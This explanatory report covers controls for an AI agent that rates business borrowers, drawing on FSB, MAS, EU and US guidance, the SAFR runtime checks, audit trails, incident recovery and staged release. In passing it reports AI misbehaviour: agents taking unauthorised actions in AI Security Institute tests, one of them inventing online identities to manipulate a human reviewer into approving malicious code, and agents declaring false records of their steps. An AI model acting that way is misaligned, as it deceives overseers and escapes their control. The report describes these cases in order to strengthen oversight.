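A Reuters report carried by CNA attributes the stronger advice to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), lists the five factors that determine how much oversight a use needs. Those factors were already in the draft, so the triggers are the more important change for a lender.

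A risk-based trigger, unlike a limit on payments, can take into account the effects of changing a score. In the earlier example, moving the furniture maker from green to amber raises the lender's provision by about 43 thousand, which might be too little to need approval. The same change for 100 similar borrowers adds about 4.3 million, so the lender needs a trigger for the night's combined changes as well as one for each borrower.

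A trigger based on cover would miss the furniture maker's false figure of 1.30. A better trigger for that error is missing accounts for the period due, which ordinary software can detect without relying on the agent's calculation.

The June draft contained more specific controls, some of which may have changed in the final version. It included lists of prohibited actions and checks that human reviewers were not approving an agent's work without examining it. According to Coru's *The 12 Practices for Responsible AI*, it also described firms that gave each agent its own identifier and required a person's approval before agents interacted with external systems. The Asian Banker adds restricted access to payments, audit trails, and dual authorisation (approval by two people) for transactions above a set value.

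Some of these controls suit a scorecard better than others. An identifier separates the agent's changes from an analyst's, and the lender could prohibit the agent from replacing a score that a person has set. Dual authorisation is less useful, because a score has no payment value to measure and two approvers can make the same mistake, as at Citibank. Checking for rubber-stamping is the best of the four for the lender's approval gate, because it tests whether reviewers find any problems.

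The reasons for the advice are clearer than its exact limits. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and that agents might stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. DIGIT mentions a life insurer's tests in which agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. The final text, as quoted by PYMNTS, also warns that firms that don't adopt AI may become less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats.

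### How voluntary the practices are

Banks care about the wording of voluntary practices because supervisors read them too. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the US law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision even though they aren't binding, and advises firms to compare their own controls with the list. A longer version on Mondaq adds that firms with mature controls can often extend them to AI instead of building a separate system. For example, a lender could add the scorecard agent to its existing reviews of database access.

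GFMA (2026), a global association for banks and other capital markets firms, urged the FSB not to let the practices and case studies in its draft become prescriptions. This worry is reasonable. If a supervisor made the 80% accuracy of the draft's credit-note assistant a minimum standard, a safe summarising tool with 78% accuracy would fail, while a scorecard agent with 82% accuracy that wrote straight to the database would pass.

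Firms can claim to follow general principles without changing much. "Appropriate human oversight" could describe an analyst who opens every set of accounts or one who approves 40 notes in four minutes. The lender would learn more from an example that includes a test, such as planting five errors a month and counting how many reviewers catch. The example can show what good oversight looks like and still be optional, as GFMA wants.

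JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with the Board's approach. Its reply lists the bank's own controls on agents, including separate identities, least privilege, limits beyond which an agent must refer a matter to a person, and staff's ability to override the agent. A bank that already has these controls gives up little by supporting voluntary practices that recommend them, so its support is weaker evidence of what they would cost a small lender that had to buy or build them.

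Andrew J. Devin, who replied as an individual, asked whether the final practices should specify what evidence makes an important AI-assisted decision defensible. In the furniture maker's case, the lender's audit trail would supply much of that evidence if it also recorded the formula and the rule in force that day.

The replies listed in FSB (2026) include those from bankers' associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, an association of US property insurers, and groups that work on AI. Large firms and their associations have staff to write such replies, so they probably represent the concerns of large firms better than the concerns of small lenders.

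### Should firms treat agents like staff?

The phrase "synthetic employees" caused one of the clearest disagreements. Reports on the final text say the dropped passage told firms to treat AI as synthetic employees. TechCentral's account of the June draft says only that firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to treat agents as synthetic employees.

Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, a US law firm, argue for controlling AI agents much as firms control employees. A practical reason to do so is that a bank already knows how to give a new employee an identity, a job description, a manager and limited access, and how to remove that access when the person leaves. Using the same process for the scorecard agent would make it less likely to keep running for years after its sponsor has changed jobs, and would give staff a named manager to call when a score looks wrong.

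The comparison between agents and staff fails where personnel controls depend on how people behave. A warning, a bonus or the threat of dismissal can make an analyst more careful, but an agent has no career to protect. An analyst who has handled 300 credit files well can usually handle the next one, even if its layout is unusual, whereas an agent with the same record may misread a page that a trainee would read easily.

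A manager also learns less of lasting value from an agent's probation than from an employee's. An agent can pass six months of probation and behave differently the next day because its supplier has changed the model or a colleague has edited its prompt. A yearly check, like a performance review, would come too late to catch such a change.

Using the agent is also, in effect, employing the same analyst 400 times at once, and a personnel process has no equivalent of that. If one of ten analysts misunderstands an accounting package, the mistake affects only her share of the borrowers, but the agent could repeat it across the whole book.

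Separating access from trust resolves much of the dispute. The lender can manage an agent's access as it manages its staff's, with identities, access reviews, named managers and leaving procedures. But it shouldn't assume that an agent that behaves well in familiar cases will behave well in unfamiliar ones, or blame the agent when something goes wrong. The FSB was right to drop the phrase, because "employee" suggests that the lender can rely on trust as well as access controls, and trust doesn't work for agents.

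### What supervisors in Singapore, Europe and the US expect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. MAS can consider a breach of its guidelines when it assesses how risky a firm is, although a breach is not an offence. A MAS guideline therefore has more practical force than an FSB practice, because MAS also supervises the firm.

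The draft guidelines on which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 covered all financial institutions and explicitly included AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The scorecard agent would probably rate high on all three, because a wrong colour can affect credit and provisions, a language model is hard to explain, and scores take effect before anyone checks them. If the agent needed approval before moving a borrower to red, the lender would rely on it less for those scores, but just as much for the ones that stay green.

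An inventory helps with the common problem of unrecorded AI. A lender may have bought the scorecard agent as an add-on to its credit software without anyone recording it as AI. Without an inventory entry, the lender may not realize that it needs to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model.

European guidance on monitoring borrowers predates AI agents. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published guidelines on loan origination and monitoring in 2020 that call on banks to review borrowers regularly, watch for early signs of trouble and monitor whether borrowers keep to the terms of their loans. Banks and their supervisors must make every effort to comply with EBA guidelines, and a national supervisor that doesn't intend to comply has to explain why.

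Under these guidelines, the bank's main problem in the furniture maker's case is that it failed to notice that the borrower had broken its loan terms, not that it used AI. The bank would have to explain the same failure if a script or a tired analyst had caused it. Even when an agent correctly records "not scored" because the accounts are late, the bank still has to get the accounts.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from programmes in which firms test AI. These examples can help a lender find gaps in its controls, but they don't replace the rules that apply to its business. Much UK lending to companies falls outside the authority's consumer credit rules.

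FINRA's 2026 report for US brokerage firms warns that agents may act without a person checking them, go beyond what the user intended, and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve people, and how to log and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A firm whose agent updates internal risk ratings for client accounts therefore can't exclude those ratings from its supervisory system just because clients don't see them.

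For US banks, the harder problem is deciding whether an agent counts as a model. The 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that predicts the chance of default fits that definition, but dividing 1,260 by 1,050 arguably doesn't, because it is arithmetic on reported figures. The language model that finds the 1,260 is harder to classify because it uses statistical methods to produce a number it is meant to copy, not estimate.

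US agencies have since revised the guidance. Devin says the new version still emphasises risk-based governance, but that doesn't establish whether it covers agents. A US bank should check the scope of the revised text before assuming that the agent needs either full model validation or none.

Even if the guidance does not cover the agent, separate US safety and soundness standards call on insured banks to have suitable internal controls and a system for identifying problem loans. If a bank falls short, regulators can require it to submit a plan for fixing the problem and can enforce that plan. The scorecard is part of the system for identifying problem loans, so an examiner can ask why it missed the furniture maker without first deciding whether the agent is a model.

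### Individuals and companies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals (not companies) or establish their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The furniture maker is a company, so scoring it doesn't make the agent high-risk under this rule. But a lender's 400 business borrowers may well include sole traders, whose business and personal finances are legally the same. The credit-scoring duties probably cover the agent's work on those borrowers. The rule could also apply if the agent assesses a company director who has personally guaranteed a loan.

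The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. They must also design the system to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

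A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. Before using AI to score individuals' credit, it must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role in them.

A lender that buys an agent can become a provider, not just a deployer, if it gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that wasn't high-risk. Suppose the supplier sells an office agent for reading documents, and the lender writes a prompt that makes it rate sole traders. The lender may then have to produce the technical documentation itself, even though it can't inspect the inner workings of the language model.

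How the lender divides the work between the agent and ordinary code could also matter. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. An agent that copies a cash flow figure from a PDF into a form looks much closer to that example than one that chooses the colour. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, for example by using personal data to evaluate their economic situation. A lender should get legal advice before relying on the exemption for sole traders.

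EU data protection law already restricts some automated decisions about individuals. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. That case concerned a score passed between firms, but the same reasoning could apply to a sole trader's internal rating if loan officers almost always follow it, even though a person formally makes the decision.

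Using one set of controls for all borrowers is probably simpler for a lender than running a separate workflow with stricter controls for individuals. The agent reads the same kinds of documents in both cases, and a company with 20 employees can suffer as much from a wrong score as a sole trader can. The lender would still need a reliable field in its loan database to identify individuals, because only they have the additional legal rights.

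### When a score affects credit or published accounts in the US

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, covers business borrowers as well as consumers. It requires lenders to tell applicants when they refuse credit. A business with annual revenue above $1 million can generally ask in writing for the reasons, and the lender must then give the specific ones it relied on. Smaller businesses have rights closer to those of consumers.

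Changing an internal rating from green to amber doesn't by itself require a notice, but the reasons for the rating matter if the lender later refuses the furniture maker a larger overdraft because of it. "Cash flow insufficient to cover debt" is a specific reason, but it would be false if the agent had divided nine months of cash flow by a full year of debt service. The source link lets the lender check the reason before sending the notice.

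Whether financial reporting rules apply to a score depends more on how the score is later used than on who the borrower is. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to assess their internal control over financial reporting each year. These are the controls that give reasonable assurance that the published accounts are reliable. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Separate banking rules place similar duties on large insured banks, including unlisted ones.

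The scorecard probably falls outside these rules if owners use it only to decide whom to call, but it falls within them if its colour helps determine the provision for loan losses. The same test applies in an ordinary finance department. An agent that rates suppliers to decide which need a visit has little effect on the accounts, but an agent that estimates unpaid supplier bills at month-end contributes directly to them.

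US accounting rules require a provision for losses over a loan's whole expected life from the start. Under IFRS 9, the international standard used in the earlier example, a fall to amber switched the furniture maker's provision from twelve months of losses to four years. Under the US rules it doesn't, but it can still raise the expected loss rate. If a US lender expects to lose 0.8% a year on green borrowers and 1.2% on amber ones, the same four yearly balances give a provision of 72 thousand at green and 108 thousand at amber.

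One wrong colour therefore leaves the provision 36 thousand short, which is too little to matter in most lenders' accounts. If the agent makes the same error for 100 similar borrowers, the shortfall is 3.6 million. A control problem is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would not prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time. A lender could have a material weakness even in a year when every published figure was right, and management can't call its controls effective while one exists.

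US auditing standards let an auditor who has tested a fully automated control rely on that test in later years if the program hasn't changed and the company properly controls access and changes. An auditor can do this for the code that divides cash flow by debt service, but not for the agent, whose steps can vary between runs. If the formula and the thresholds stay in code, the auditor has less to retest, mainly the agent's reading of the accounts and the checks on what it read.

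## Controls applied to one scorecard workflow

Regulators tell the lender to control its agent but mostly let the lender decide which actions the agent may take alone. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a July 2026 white paper, proposes a way to make that decision for each action just before it happens. MAS, Singapore's financial supervisor, published the paper with financial institutions and technology firms.

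SAFR is an industry proposal. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't predict what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's legal commentary *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR one day, because earlier voluntary AI frameworks came to shape how MAS supervises firms.

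### What SAFR checks before an agent acts

Under SAFR, an agent must declare each action before other software carries it out. The declaration, called a governance envelope, states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For the furniture maker, the agent would propose changing the score from green to amber, give the cover of 1.20 as the reason, and link to the page that shows cash flow of 1,260 thousand.

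Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process the envelope. The first checks the agent's identity against a register of approved agents before anything else happens. The second, the controls repository, holds the firm's rules, which may come from its own policies, regulation, product terms or a user's instructions. The third, the disposition engine, applies those rules to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". The fourth is an audit log that accepts new entries but no edits and makes tampering evident.

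*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that help decide the outcome: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The furniture maker's new score is easy to reverse in the database. But it raises the provision by about 43 thousand and could lead to the company losing its overdraft, so the lender has good reason to escalate it.

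SAFR also criticises the usual way firms escalate, "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Each of the lender's approval requests therefore needs a named reviewer and a time limit, and silence must never count as approval.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install these checks. In one, the agent produces the record before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway suits the lender better because it doesn't rely on the agent to ask for a check. Microsoft says more generally that controls cannot guarantee what an agent will do if they are inside an environment it can influence.

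There is little evidence yet on how well SAFR works. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that, according to MAS, industry members have applied it to payments and treasury work, document reviews in wealth management, and drafts for clients. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* says participants "tested" the approach. Neither gives figures for how many harmful actions the checks stopped or how many legitimate ones they blocked.

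*Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports lessons from SAFR's first phase, which the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, set out in November 2026. Agents need clear limits, established authority to act for someone, and enough autonomy to be useful. These principles are sensible, but they aren't measurements, so they don't show whether SAFR works for internal ratings. The trials MAS plans next won't show that either, because they cover company treasuries and payments.

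*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that checks at the moment of action enforce limits that nobody outside the firm can inspect, unless the firm states those limits in a separate document. The lender can fit this document on one page.

### Which actions run alone, wait or stay off limits

| Action | Main risk | Can the lender reverse it? | Control | Person accountable |
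|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read accounts | Wrong period, currency or company | Yes, until someone relies on the figure | Unattended; software blocks files that fail its checks | Loan data manager |
| Save a draft score | An error joins the queue | Yes | Unattended; separate table that feeds no decisions | Credit monitoring manager |
| Publish an unchanged score | A borrower in trouble stays green | The score, yes; the missed call, no | Unattended after automated checks; audits afterwards | Credit monitoring manager |
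| Publish a colour change | Wrong credit decisions and provisions | The score, yes; the decisions, only partly | Approval gate | Analyst who approves it |
| Message the owner | False alarm or false comfort | No | Unattended; fixed wording and recipient | Credit monitoring manager |
| Write to the borrower | Disclosure, or a promise the lender didn't intend | No | Barred; a person writes | Owner |
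| Alter a credit limit | A sound business loses cash, or a weak one borrows more | Only partly | Barred; a person decides | Credit officer |

The agent can read accounts and save drafts unattended because neither step changes anything that colleagues rely on. Requiring approval for them would add hundreds of clicks a month and leave reviewers less time for the scores.

Publishing unchanged scores is the hardest case to justify, because the furniture maker's false green would be published this way. The lender can use all four SAFR outcomes instead of having a person review all 400 scores. If the accounts are for the wrong period, the software denies the write and records "not scored". If cover is between 1.25 and 1.30, it publishes the score but adds it to a list for review. If cover has more than doubled since the last accounts, it holds the score until a person reviews it, which would catch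 the 6.00 calculated from the parent company's figures. It publishes the rest, and a person audits a random sample.

The credit monitoring manager is accountable for these unattended scores because she accepted the arrangement. It would be unfair to blame an owner who had no chance to check the score before it went live.

Colour upgrades and downgrades both wait at the approval gate. Upgrades need as much care as downgrades, because the owner will stop calling a borrower in trouble who is wrongly marked green. Suppose the 37 warnings in the earlier example are all downgrades, and another 20 borrowers improve. At ten minutes each, which is enough time to open the borrower's accounts, the 57 reviews take nine and a half hours a month. If nobody decides within two working days, the request goes to the manager.

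The scorecard should also show "green, change pending" so that colleagues know a change is waiting. If it showed only green, a credit officer could raise the furniture maker's overdraft limit an hour before the amber rating takes effect.

Each approval covers one borrower, one month, one colour and one source page. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who similarly tie payment approvals to an exact amount, recipient and account.

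Messages to owners go out unattended, even though nobody can take them back, because they stay inside the lender, ordinary code writes them from a score that has already passed its checks, and the lender can send a correction. A letter to the borrower is riskier because stating that the lender is content with cover of 1.20 could make the 1.25 minimum harder to enforce later. A cut in the credit limit could leave the furniture maker unable to pay wages that Friday, and restoring the limit the next week wouldn't repair the damage. The agent can rate borrowers without writing to them or cutting their limits, so the lender loses very little by barring both.

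### One complete audit-trail entry

Suppose the agent reads the right accounts on the evening of 2 November and finds that cover has fallen to 1.20. The entry for that score could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 2 November 2026, 21:14; borrower 0217 |
| Agent | Scorecard agent 01; sponsor: credit monitoring manager |
| Permission | Propose one November score for borrower 0217; expires 21:20 |
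| Versions | Model 5.2, prompt 14, formula 3, rules 9, tools 2.6 |
| Loan data | Minimum cover 1.25; debt service 1,050 thousand; loan record version 8 |
| Accounts | Twelve months to 30 September 2026, page 4; cash flow after tax 1,260 thousand; file fingerprint 7c1e…90 |
| Calculation | 1,260 / 1,050 = 1.20 |
| Automated checks | Period, currency, scale, company and source link all passed; four seconds |
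| Proposal | Green to amber; scorecard version 17 |
| Outcome | Escalated under rule 4, which covers every colour change |
| Model's explanation | "Cash flow after tax gives cover of 1.20, below the required 1.25." |
| Review | Analyst R. Lim opened page 4 at 10:24 on 3 November, entered amber before seeing the proposal, and approved it at 10:32; total wait 13 hours 18 minutes |
| Change | Amber at 10:32; scorecard version 18; request key 0217-2026-11-score |
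| Note | Draft 1 saved at 10:32; unsigned |
| Message | Colour-change template 2; delivered to owner J. Patel at 10:33 |
| Seal | Fingerprint of this entry and the previous one |

According to Boksic, SAFR's log must record the envelope, the mandate, the outcome, the rules behind it and how long each stage took. The lender also records the delivered message and both scorecard versions, because staff will need them if they have to correct the score.

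A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. If someone changes one digit in the accounts, the code changes too, so the lender can later show that the file in its archive is the one the agent read. Each log entry also contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the start, so the lender should store the latest fingerprint in a system that the log's administrators can't edit.

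The version numbers matter when rules change. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes pinning the fingerprint of the current policy so that software can reject requests made under an old one, but notes that this doesn't show whether the policy is good. If the lender approves a formula that mistakenly leaves out tax, every entry will accurately record the wrong formula.

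*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further with receipts that both the agent and the checking service sign, and that others can verify later by replaying the evaluation. For the furniture maker, an auditor could rerun formula 3 and rules 9 on the stored figures and should get 1.20 and "escalated" every time. The language model, however, may read page 4 differently on a second attempt.

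### What the model's explanation can prove

If the gateway records the explanation, investigators can prove that the model produced those words during that run. They may also be able to see what the analyst had in front of her when she approved the score.

The explanation doesn't prove that its stated reasons led to the result. A language model produces explanations the same way as any other text, so it can give a sensible reason for a figure that it actually picked for a different reason. Suppose 1,260 is the correct figure, but the model took it because it was the last number on the page. The model could still write that it had looked for cash flow after tax.

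The model's explanation does not prove that a check took place. If the model writes "I confirmed the reporting period", the lender still needs evidence, such as the log entry showing that the software compared 30 September with the period due. SAFR warns that an attack could make an agent declare a false but consistent record of its steps, as Boksic notes. The systems that receive the agent's requests should therefore record them, so that the lender can compare that record with the agent's account. Boksic's employer, Treblle, gains from this warning because it sells software that records such traffic, but the remedy is sound.

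An agent's explanation can also mislead the person at the approval gate. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve malicious code. The scorecard agent can't create online identities, but its reviewers should still see the source page before they read its explanation.

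The lender can test a model's explanation by changing the accounts in copies of 50 old files. If the explanation is that the model uses cash flow after tax, staff can move, rename or remove that line. A model that follows this rule should find the line when it has moved and report nothing when it is missing. The test shows how the model usually behaves, but it doesn't prove what happened on 2 November.

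Even a false explanation may help investigators. If the explanation for one borrower is that the agent used "the latest accounts available, to 30 June", investigators could search for that phrase to find every borrower with the same problem.

### Recovering from a bad run

Suppose instead that the 2 November run went wrong because an accounting package used by 100 borrowers, including the furniture maker, had changed its layout. The agent reads pre-tax cash flow for all of them. The furniture maker's cover comes out at 1.33, so it is one of nine borrowers that stay green when they should turn amber. An analyst who misreads the new layout also approves three false upgrades. The other 88 borrowers have the right colour but the wrong ratio.

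**Detect.** The batch check doesn't stop this run because few colours change. A random audit finds the problem if the auditor checks ratios as well as colours. A sample of 50 from the 400 borrowers would almost certainly include at least one of the 100 wrong ratios, but it would miss all 12 wrong colours about one time in five. On 11 November, an auditor opens one set of accounts and sees the tax line. She then uses the audit trail to list every borrower whose accounts had the new layout.

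To stop the agent, the manager withdraws its permissions, freezes the queue of proposed scores and holds all unsent messages. She should be able to do this without calling the supplier, and should practise it twice a year. The agent's files are evidence, so nobody deletes them yet. Nobody edits the prompt yet either, because Knight Capital's staff made their losses worse by changing software before they understood the fault.

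**Restoring earlier scores.** The lender should correct only the 100 affected records, adding a new version to each instead of deleting the wrong one. Restoring the whole database from a backup of 1 November would be simplest, but it would also erase 300 sound scores and nine days of analysts' work. If a person has changed a score since the run, the software leaves it alone and alerts the owner.

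October's score may be wrong too. The furniture maker was green in October and should now be amber, so restoring green would repeat the error. Each affected scorecard should instead show "under review", with the last confirmed score and its date, until someone has worked out the right cover. The lender also has to correct copies elsewhere, such as those in the provisions system and a spreadsheet saved for a meeting.

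When the lender corrects a score, it should also correct any message based on the old one. Everyone who opens the scorecard sees the new value, but the owner still has her copy of the message. Suppose she read on 3 November that nothing had changed, forwarded the message to a colleague and told the furniture maker to expect a larger overdraft. Some email systems can recall an unread message, but she has already read this one, and a recall would not withdraw what she told the borrower. The lender can only send a second message with the correction, which she may miss.

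The correction should give the old figure, the new figure and the action required, and ask for a reply. A person should phone the 12 owners whose colours were wrong. The other 88 can get an email, with a reminder if they don't answer. Holding routine messages until the next afternoon gives staff a morning to find problems and stop the messages before they are sent.

Every credit decision should record the scorecard version it used. The lender can then search for decisions based on the 12 wrong colours between 2 and 11 November. It might find two larger overdrafts, which a credit officer has to reconsider, though she may not be able to withdraw one the lender has already agreed. The month-end provisions haven't run yet, so they need no correction.

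If an owner didn't phone the furniture maker because it was rated green, the search won't find any record of that choice. The staff handling the incident therefore have to ask all 12 owners what they would have done differently, and the first answer will often be that they would have called the borrower that day.

### Releasing the agent in stages

A new agent shouldn't make changes unattended at first. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes a release sequence for financial agents that includes validation, fixed test cases, shadow mode, a deployment receipt, live enforcement and, finally, rollback. In shadow mode, the agent does the work but its results have no effect.

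The lender has already tested its agent on 300 past cases. These four stages could follow.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move forward | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel run, two months | Write to a table that nobody uses; send nothing | At most 2 wrong among about 726 unchanged scores | With 3 or more wrong, fix the cause and restart the count |
| 2. Full approval, two months | Publish each score and send its message after a person approves it | Reviewers catch at least 8 of 10 planted errors; no missing, duplicate or misdirected messages | More than 3 wrong unchanged scores in one month's proposals |
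| 3. Limited unattended writes, six months | Publish unchanged scores for 100 borrowers with small loans and familiar accounts | At most 1 wrong in 600 scores, with a person auditing every one | 2 wrong |
| 4. Whole book | Publish all unchanged scores that pass the checks | Final stage | 2 wrong in any three months, with 50 random audits a month |

The first test counts unchanged scores because those are the ones the agent will later publish on its own. The earlier example had 363 borrowers without a warning each month, or 726 in two months. Analysts still rate every borrower by hand during this stage, and a third person settles any differences. If two of the 726 scores are wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

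Requiring a perfect result would be too strict. An agent that gets one unchanged score in 500 wrong has an 82% chance of making no more than two errors in 726, but only a 23% chance of making none. The agent in the earlier example, which missed two deteriorating borrowers a month, would pass about one time in four, so the lender would probably have to improve it before going further. These figures assume that errors are independent.

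The final stage needs a rule that is triggered by a serious problem but not by every isolated mistake. Three months of audits cover 150 scores. An agent that is wrong once in 500 scores would make at least two errors in about 4% of such periods, while one that is wrong once in 50 would do so in about 80%. If auditors miss errors, the rule will take longer to trigger.

Some events should stop the agent immediately, even if its average results are good. These include writing outside its permissions, sending a borrower's data to the wrong person, and changing a score that an analyst set. After such an event, the agent returns to stage 2 or earlier. This takes minutes, because a faulty agent can spoil hundreds of records in a night. Moving forward takes months, since a delay only uses some analysts' time.

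Colour changes still need approval in every live stage. The agent remains barred from handling letters to borrowers or credit limits, however accurately it rates borrowers, because accurate ratings are little evidence that it can do either well.

### When the model or a tool changes

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* describes an agent as a language model with its prompts, tools, memory and guardrails, and includes change control among its steps. How much the lender must retest depends on what changes.

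| Change | Tests before use | Stage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the note | Past notes with known figures | Same stage |
| Scoring prompt or formula | 300 past cases and one parallel run | Same stage if it passes |
| New model version | Past cases three times each, planted faults, injection attacks, one month in parallel | Stage 2 |
| New tool or wider access | A new risk assessment, then the same tests as for a model | Stage 2 |
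| New layout in borrowers' accounts | 20 sets of accounts in that layout | Approval for those borrowers only |

Running the old and new models side by side makes comparing them much faster. If they give different colours for nine of 400 borrowers, a reviewer can decide which colour is right for all nine in an hour and a half. But the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both models make, so the lender also needs past cases for which people have already established the right answer.

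The supplier contract should let the lender stay on a fixed model version and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. Three months' notice would leave time for the parallel run and for repairs if the new version fails.

A supplier might still change something without telling the firm. To check for this, the agent could rate 20 test borrowers with known scores each night before it works on live records. If a change makes the agent wrong on one case in ten, the test has an 88% chance of revealing it that night. The chance falls to 18% if the agent is wrong on one case in 100, so the monthly audits have to find these rarer errors. If the agent gives any test borrower the wrong colour, the software should hold that night's run until the manager knows why.
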